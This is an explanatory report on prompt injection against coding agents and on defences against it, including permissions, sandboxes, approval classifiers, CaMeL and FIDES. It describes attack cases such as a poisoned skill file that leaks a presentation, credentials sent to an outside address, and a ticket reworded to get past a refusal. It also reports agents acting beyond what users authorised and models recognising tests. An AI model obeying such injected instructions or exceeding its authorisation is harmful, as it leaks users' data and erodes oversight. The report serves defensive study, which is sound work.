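In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 in coding scenarios against adaptive attackers that had 200 attempts at each one. Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% for the attackers, citing Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

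Newer models don't always do better, though. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. If that includes this coding test, Mythos Preview had an even lower rate than Mythos 5.

OpenAI's published figures cover attacks through a model's tools in general, not just coding or browsing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra, and 2.94% against another, Luna. Direct attacks on Sol by GPT-Red succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

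According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in October. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks was about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed the attacks as well as the model. OpenAI has nearly eliminated failures on the direct attacks in its tests, but coding agents mostly face indirect ones.

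Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly, according to an Anthropic system card from February 2026 that covered four types of agent. For one type, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These rates come from different tests, so they can't show which company's models are safer. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included injection results but didn't separate them by type of agent. A common outside test would be more useful. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one by the security company Gray Swan, but the ranking doesn't show how often attacks still worked.

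Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If the trend has continued, the newer models may well obey injected instructions less often.

Low rates in a developer's own tests call for some caution. In September, OpenAI added a note to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take account of evidence that models can recognise tests. This also applies to injection, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would during ordinary work.

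### Tests with malicious skill files

Eight days after Anthropic introduced skills, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) showed in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that an attack could take little effort. They added a line to Anthropic's PowerPoint skill telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code ran it and told the user it had made a backup. It didn't ask for permission first because the user had already approved similar commands for the future.

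Claude's web interface blocked the upload because it restricted network access. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude showed the user a link containing a password from the presentation. Opening the link would leak the password. Both attacks worked, but the paper gives no success rates.

The same three researchers and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Snyk then built a benchmark. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, took 23 skills, hid malicious instructions in them and gave agents ordinary tasks that used the skills. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in those companies' own coding agents. The benchmark has 202 pairs of an injection and a task, of two kinds:

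- In 76 pairs, the instruction is obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them as ransomware does.
- In 126 pairs, the harm depends on context. Uploading a file to a server, for example, is fine if the company uses that server for backups and a leak if an attacker owns it.

The table shows how often agents carried out obviously harmful instructions. The last column gives the share of injections that worked in at least one of five positions in the skill file.

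| Model | One try | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The columns come from different sets of injections (82 and 36), so small differences between them mean little. The attacks were also simple. The researchers tried several positions but didn't otherwise adapt the attacks to each model, and they expect a determined attacker could do much better.

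The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 80%, close to the 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on context-dependent instructions when nothing told the agent whether the action was allowed. Rates for the other models were as low as 41.0%. An agent that backs up a file in this situation may be behaving reasonably, so these figures overstate how often agents took harmful actions they should have refused. The single-try rates for obviously harmful instructions are better evidence of danger, and several of them are high enough to be a concern.

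Hiding the harmful part in a script made attacks more effective. Instructions that were obviously harmful worked 62.8% of the time through a script and 53.7% of the time as plain text. For instructions whose harm depended on context, the rates were 71.8% and 53.8%. Schmotz and colleagues found that models often ran a script without checking it first.

The paper concludes that larger and more capable models won't solve the problem. The results partly support this, since the small Haiku 4.5 obeyed injected instructions less often than the larger Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 obeyed them far less often than most of its competitors, so how developers build a model also matters. The benchmark compared models from one period, and current models would probably do better on it. However, a rate of 0.41% against injections in a coding test may not apply to malicious skills.

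### Why a model can't just ignore instructions in a skill

Many defences assume that outside text shouldn't contain instructions. Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo (2024) put their attacks in tool output, where a command tends to stand out from the surrounding data. In a skill, however, a malicious instruction is one line in a file full of instructions, so a classifier that only looked for instructions would flag every skill.

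Ranking instructions by source has a similar problem. An agent that gave a skill no more authority than a web page would ignore the skill's legitimate instructions along with any malicious ones, making the skill useless. But if the agent gave the skill the same authority as the user, a malicious line in the skill would have that authority too. Li and colleagues argue that in practice a skill gets a high rank and keeps it, because one approval at installation lets its instructions direct the agent from then on.

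A skill's short description is an even better place for an injection, because the agent loads it into the system prompt at startup. Schmotz and colleagues tested this on three models with context-dependent instructions. Without a warning in the system prompt, adding a malicious sentence to the description raised the average attack success rate from 46.8% to 64.5%. A warning that the action was forbidden reduced the rate to 26.1%, but the added sentence raised it again to 43.7%, cancelling most of the warning's benefit.

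More careful models aren't a complete answer either, because some refuse work that the company has authorised. When the researchers tested each context-dependent instruction with a policy that explicitly allowed the action, some models carried it out less often than with no policy.

The researchers found the same trade-off when they asked models to screen skills before installation. The models approved between 88% and 99% of the unaltered skills and rejected most of those with injections. But most models also kept rejecting skills whose unusual instructions the policy allowed. A company using such a screener could avoid many malicious skills but might also reject some that do what it wants.

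Skills often lack the information a model needs to decide these cases. A model can't tell who controls a backup server from a sentence calling it "our central server". Either the model needs a reliable list of the company's servers, or a control outside the model needs to limit where it can send data.

### What repeated tries do to a low success rate

If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

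1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker needs 69 tries for better than even odds.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
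| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the success rate of injection attacks to a tenth gives the same protection as allowing a tenth as many attempts. For a project that lets anyone open an issue and runs an agent on each one, limiting who can start the agent may therefore be as valuable as switching to a much better model.

The formula also shows why it matters whether a published rate is per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios, which would be a serious weakness. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model resisted the attacks in almost every scenario.

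Real tries aren't independent, however, because small variations on an attack often fail for the same reason as the original. With a 15.9% success rate, five independent tries against Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, but when injections were placed in five different positions, at least one position worked for only 19.4% of them. For GPT-5.2, the expected rate was 64% and the measured rate was 38.9%.

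Anthropic's February results show a similar pattern over more attempts. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries were independent, about 8 would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 24 would have exceeded 99%. Some cases were probably easy to attack while others resisted nearly every attempt, a difference the average rate doesn't show.

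Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs reworded her Jira tickets after Cursor refused them, and a later version worked. An attacker can practise privately on the same model and send the victim only the version that works best, so a single attempt may have a high chance of success. If 100 attempts had an average success rate of 1% but depended on each other, the chance that at least one succeeded could range from 1%, if they all succeeded or failed together, to 100%, if exactly one always succeeded.

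Defenders also learn from attacks, whether they fail or succeed. A project can block an account that keeps filing hostile issues, and a model developer can train the next model on attacks that worked. This helps most when somebody notices the failed attacks, but an agent that silently ignores a malicious instruction may leave nothing to investigate.

An attacker can also make many attempts at once by putting one injection where thousands of agents will read it. If 10,000 agents read the same page and each has a 0.41% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is 41, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents use the same model, most pages could affect none of them while an occasional page affects thousands. A rate that seems acceptable to one developer can still be dangerous across all the users of a popular package.

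### Can training solve the problem?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that no training can make models reliably separate instructions from data. Others agree that some risk remains but think falling attack success rates make it manageable.

Both sides can agree that a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and that training changes how it responds to them without separating the two. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its training will stop every adaptive attack. The optimistic position doesn't depend on stopping every attack. Companies keep using email even though people fall for fraudulent messages, because they can limit the damage.

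The pessimists expect attackers to search until they find one of the failures that remain. Google argues that resistant models, combined with other protections, force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or require more resources. Both effects are plausible. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% in Anthropic's coding tests should make attacks harder, but the February results show that an attacker with 200 attempts can still succeed. Attacks may also become easier, since attackers can use AI models to write and test injections, as the developers' own automated attackers do.

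Better models reduce the chance of an attack succeeding, but whether the remaining risk is manageable also depends on how much damage a successful attack can do, which better models don't change. A 1% success rate might be a nuisance if the agent can only propose changes to a website's help pages and a person reads each proposal. The same rate would be alarming for an agent that holds a token for publishing a widely used package.

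Skills strengthen the pessimists' case. Li and colleagues list the missing boundary between data and instructions among the problems that incremental fixes alone can't solve. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would follow a malicious line in a skill if it treated the whole skill as instructions. Training could still teach the model to refuse obvious harm, as the lower rates for some models in Skill-Inject suggest, but it couldn't supply facts the model lacks, such as who owns a server.

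Lower attack success rates are valuable, particularly when attackers have few tries and an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. But none of the published results supports relying on the model alone to resist attacks when the agent can do serious damage. An indirect attack success rate of 2.87% is a large improvement on Gemini 2.5's 53.6% in 2025, even allowing for the different tests. It would still be far too high for an agent that reads strangers' text all day while holding a company's publishing keys.

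## Permissions, approval prompts and sandboxes

A developer who can't rely on the model can still limit what a manipulated agent is able to do. Suppose the agent working on issue 412 obeys a hostile instruction to read the developer's cloud key and send it to a stranger's website. Three kinds of control could prevent the leak:

- A permission is a rule about what the agent may do, such as running the project's tests but not publishing a release.
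- An approval is a yes to one particular action, which a person or another model gives when the agent asks.
- Isolation makes an action impossible. If the operating system won't let the agent's commands open the key file, the model's mistake does no harm.

Approval and isolation are easy to confuse because products combine them. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox and needs approval to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that lets a second model decide whether to grant that approval. The sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same.

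### Why approval prompts wear out

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

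Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

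The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing of their own, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces the prompts. But neither point explains why refusals fell as sessions went on.

Reviewing generated code carefully is no substitute for checking an agent's actions before approving them, because the finished code doesn't show which files the agent read or which websites it contacted. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarises a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

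Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Some users write rules that are broader than they look. For example, permission to run any Python script is in practice permission to run anything. Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can correct a long task that has gone off course, but it does little to stop a leak that takes one command.

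These figures weaken the case for the exception in Meta's Rule of Two, which lets an agent have all three dangerous properties if a person approves its actions. People may judge a few large decisions better than many small ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably turned down because of their quality.

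### Letting a second model approve

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not file reads or edits inside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A quick check flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower one reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones.

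The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. Instructions in a hostile bug report therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can a manipulated agent's justification for its action. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection.

| Test of the classifier | Quick check alone | Both stages |
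|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The 17% is based on about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

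The slower stage makes the system more convenient by preventing about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also triples the number of attempted leaks that get through. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, reducing its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. The classifier makes people who approve nearly everything much safer. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

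Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test the agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded with all approval prompts off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The effect of a reviewing model is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test excluded both companies' own browser safeguards.

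Auto-review saves work by checking only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections. The user therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720.

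A classifier can catch mistakes that a sandbox would allow. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The command was valid and the address legitimate, so the mistake could be detected only by comparing the command with the request.

The same reliance on the user's request can be a weakness. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. Because the user had typed the instruction, a check on the user's intent would not have caught the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

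### How a sandbox works

On a developer's machine, the operating system usually enforces the sandbox. The limits then apply to every program a command starts, including a skill's scripts. A full setup has three parts:

1. The developer chooses a workspace, normally the project folder. The agent's commands can write there and almost nowhere else. A stricter setup also stops them from reading private files elsewhere on the machine.
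2. Commands have no direct connection to the internet. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic, compares each address with an allowlist of approved ones. It refuses the others or asks the user.
3. Credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which checks the request and adds the real token.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that commands in Claude Code's web version hold only a limited credential for a proxy, rather than the GitHub token. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed branch, and then attaches the token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the project and removes them before the agent starts.

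Commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits don't need approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, so people had fewer tiring decisions to make.

Agents need both file and network limits. To leak an SSH key, for example, an agent's commands must be able to read the key and send it somewhere, so the key leaks only if both limits fail. If each limit failed independently 5% of the time, both would fail together 0.25% of the time. In practice they often fail together, because a developer who turns on full access removes both at once. Each limit also protects the other. For example, a command that could change any file might be able to undo the network restrictions.

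Private code in the workspace has less protection because the agent has to read it, so only the network limit can prevent a leak. Neither limit stops the agent from damaging files it is supposed to edit. Codex reduces this risk by making the folder that holds the project's version history read-only.

### When an approved address is still a sink

A network allowlist doesn't prevent a leak if the attacker can read what the agent posts to an approved site. Anthropic learned this from a researcher's report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist.

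Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as permission to do everything the agent can do at that address. Its fix was to accept only requests that carry the credential issued for that session. GitHub is a difficult case for coding agents because an agent may need the site to download code, but anyone can read a comment the agent posts on a public issue.

According to OpenAI (2026), its staff use Codex with lists of approved and blocked sites and an approval prompt for unfamiliar ones. The blocked list includes a site for sharing pasted text. Blocking it is a sensible precaution, though a company could never list every site that accepts posts.

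### What the products do by default

Codex and Claude Code differ more in their default settings than in their features. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The workspace, including temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
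| Network for sandboxed commands | Off | Through a proxy, with no sites approved at first |
| Who approves exceptions | The user, unless Auto-review is on | The auto mode classifier |

Anthropic's engineers have written that the classifier is one layer of protection inside a sandbox and doesn't replace the sandbox. By default, though, Claude Code uses the classifier without a sandbox. Codex's default is safer against a manipulated model but interrupts the user more often.

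Claude Code's sandbox leaves gaps even when it is turned on. Sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox doesn't restrict the built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules, or local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. On Windows, it works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. OpenAI notes that Codex can also make chosen files unreadable, so its users should check that setting too.

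GitHub Copilot now has a built-in sandbox too, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026). Google's coding tools Gemini CLI and Antigravity also have one, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. A built-in sandbox may be off or may not cover every tool, as with Claude Code. A developer choosing between these products should check whether the sandbox is on, which tools it covers and which files commands can read.

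Developers can also add their own limits. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox that can access only approved folders and sites. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of putting an MCP server inside Codex's sandbox, which would close one of the larger gaps.

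### One developer's setup

Suppose issue 412 is in the public repository of a software library whose maintainer also has private repositories. The maintainer's agent can run commands, fetch web pages and use GitHub through an MCP server whose token covers all these repositories. The project folder contains a cloud key. A hostile issue could start any of the flows in the table, which shows the effect of each measure on its own.

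| Toxic flow | Network allowlist | Token for one repository | Secrets out of reach | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key sent to the attacker's website | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Cloud key published in a pull request | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Private repository published in a pull request | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Branches deleted on GitHub | Open | Limited to the library | Open | Closed |

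The allowlist blocks only one flow because it must still let the agent reach GitHub. It also has to cover the web tool, since the limits on shell commands may not apply there. With the allowlist in place, the agent can't install a package or open unfamiliar documentation until someone approves the address.

A token that covers only the library prevents the agent from reading the other repositories through GitHub. The developer has to create and renew more tokens, and needs a broader one for a change that affects two repositories.

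Moving the cloud key out of the project folder helps only if the agent's tools can't read its new location. Tests that need the key will then fail unless the developer runs them separately or sets up a program that supplies it. The agent's tools also shouldn't be able to read copies of private repositories on the laptop.

With separate agents, one reads the issue and web pages but can't open private files or change anything, and the other writes the fix without reading outside text. This closes all four flows if the developer checks what passes between the agents, but checking takes time, and a summary may leave out the detail that explains the bug. Having the first agent return structured facts would be quicker. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the second agent trusts those facts more than the original page, because the attacker may have influenced them.

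For this developer, limiting the token to one repository and protecting the secrets together stop all three leaks and probably take less effort than running separate agents. An allowlist is still a useful backup against attacks like the fake Sentry report. The allowlist would matter much more if the agent were working on a private repository, because even a narrow token would have to let it read that repository.

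### Objections to relying on sandboxes

Codex's default settings block many ordinary scripts and network requests, and Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to Full Access, which has no enforced limits. A looser sandbox that people leave on may therefore protect them better than a strict one they turn off. Companies can prevent the switch, as OpenAI does by allowing its staff only the two sandboxed modes, but they then have to handle exceptions quickly enough for people to do their work.

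A sandbox also doesn't control what happens later to the files an agent writes in it. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that trusted programs outside the sandbox may act on those files. The Next Web says that Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, while Google rated the two findings about Antigravity hard to exploit and left them unpatched. Pillar objects that the attacks need only a developer who trusts a malicious repository, which is a common enough mistake to take seriously.

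Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to supervise and less reliable. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic offers them activity logs, but only after the event. When the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, any failure at startup made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only the code it runs inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some needed access to other programs on the computer. That was convenient for users, but those servers now have to be trusted like any other installed software.

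Even a well-built sandbox applies the same rule to everything a command sends. If the company's GitHub account is an approved destination, the proxy will let through both a bug fix and a copied customer list.

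## Tracking where data came from

A sandbox's proxy checks where data is going but does not record where it came from. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent works, and uses them to allow or block each action. Unlike toxic flow analysis, which maps the routes an agent could take, it checks the route the agent is taking. An agent can therefore keep its issue reader, private repositories and pull-request tool, and lose the ability to publish only after it has read both a stranger's text and private code in the same session.

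### Two labels and a rule for combining them

The integrity label records who could have influenced a piece of data, and the confidentiality label records who may see it (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026). *SPA* (2026) traces the rule for confidentiality labels to the Bell-LaPadula model and the rule for integrity labels to the Biba model, both from the 1970s.

In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or private. Anything the agent produces takes the least trusted and most secret label among its inputs:

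(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The join, written ⊔, picks the more restrictive value for each label, so reading trusted text after untrusted text doesn't restore trust. Since a model's reply may depend on anything in its prompt, a simple system gives the whole session one label and updates it after every tool result.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the people on every list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which this prevents a leak that no attacker caused. An assistant is answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see yet, and Marco has also sent Alex a message. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking.

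Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A company can require an agent's actions to satisfy both policies or just one of them. Requiring both is safest, but then the agent can't answer a stranger's public issue by itself. If either is enough, the agent can send private data to a new reader only when no outsider could have prompted it. Deleting files must satisfy the first policy, because the second doesn't prevent destruction.

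### A blocked comment

Microsoft applies the labels to the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025, in which a public issue led an agent to publish private data. In this example, meeting either condition is enough to satisfy the policy.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the session | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public | |
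| The agent reads the public issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | Allow |
| The agent reads the private file | trusted, private | untrusted, private | Allow |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | | untrusted, private | Block, or ask the developer |

The agent can read the private file even though a stranger suggested it, because reading the file discloses nothing. Posting the comment would disclose the file's contents, so the check blocks the comment whether or not the model detects the attack. The result is the same if the agent reads the private file before it reads the stranger's text.

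An agent that had read only the issue could post its comment, since it would have nothing private to reveal. It could also post if it had read only the private file, since no stranger could have instructed it to do so. Of the four possible labels, only (untrusted, private) stops a public post. That label is another form of the lethal trifecta, and the agent reaches it only in sessions that need both untrusted and private data.

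### CaMeL plans before it reads

In the blocked session, the model that chose the actions had read the issue. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in a Google DeepMind paper in March 2025, keeps that model away from outside text altogether. It extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which divides the work between a model with tools and a model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the new system and the flaw it fixes in his own. It works in five steps:

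1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see what they return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything it computes from that value.
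5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. The policies are themselves Python functions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A hostile email can't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the program is fixed before the agent reads the email. It might still get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which was the flaw in Willison's design. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an email, so the policy can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything to an unfamiliar address.

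Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't create a new branch. The guarantee assumes the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover tool poisoning. Protecting the data that moves through the plan also requires the right policies.

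CaMeL's guarantee rests on its design rather than on a mathematical proof of soundness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two places where secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking, one in how the interpreter handles conditions and one in the untracked code around it. The paper presents a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data everywhere. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard injection benchmark, the paper's agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

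CaMeL lost even more usefulness in a test by the developers of a rival defence. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31.0% for usefulness on ordinary tasks. It completed none of the tasks for a GitHub agent because its planner couldn't express them as a complete data-flow graph in advance. Competitors have a motive to find such weaknesses, but the explanation is convincing. A developer who asks an agent to fix issue 412 usually doesn't know which files need changing, and a model usually can't identify them before reading the issue report.

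CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegated work to others, each with its own CaMeL protection. Text that the first agent treated as data became part of its request to another agent, which accepted it as a trusted instruction and leaked private records. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and outside data through separate channels. The separate channels reduced the average success rate only slightly, but they close a gap that an attacker who knows about it can target. They also made the agents less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

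### FIDES carries labels through the loop

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model sees some results before it chooses its next step. When a tool returns something that would make the session's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool unread, have a second model without tools extract information from it, or open it and accept the more restrictive label.

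With issue 412, the stranger's description would go into a variable. The agent could ask the second model whether the report concerns the export function, and limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no. A policy could let the agent act on that answer without treating the whole session as untrusted. Costa and colleagues didn't restrict answers this way in their experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

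The loop can provably enforce a property called explicit secrecy: if two sets of data differ only in their secrets, running the same sequence of tool calls on both must produce identical public results. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The wider design also assumes that user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy.

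Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent posts a comment only when a private setting is on, the comment reveals the setting even if its text doesn't mention it. Closing this gap would require forbidding almost every public action once the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Leaving the gap open seems reasonable when an attacker wants a whole file, but less so when the secret is only a few bits long.

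In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with both, none did. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent. The variables are mainly meant to help the agent complete more tasks, and the table shows the percentage completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
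|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent working under the same checks. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agent.

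Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and a better model reduced it. With OpenAI's o1, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. FIDES using o1 with its checks off came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent, so the variables reduced performance only slightly. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

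### Simpler patterns and runtime rules

A developer can get some of this protection without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
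|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
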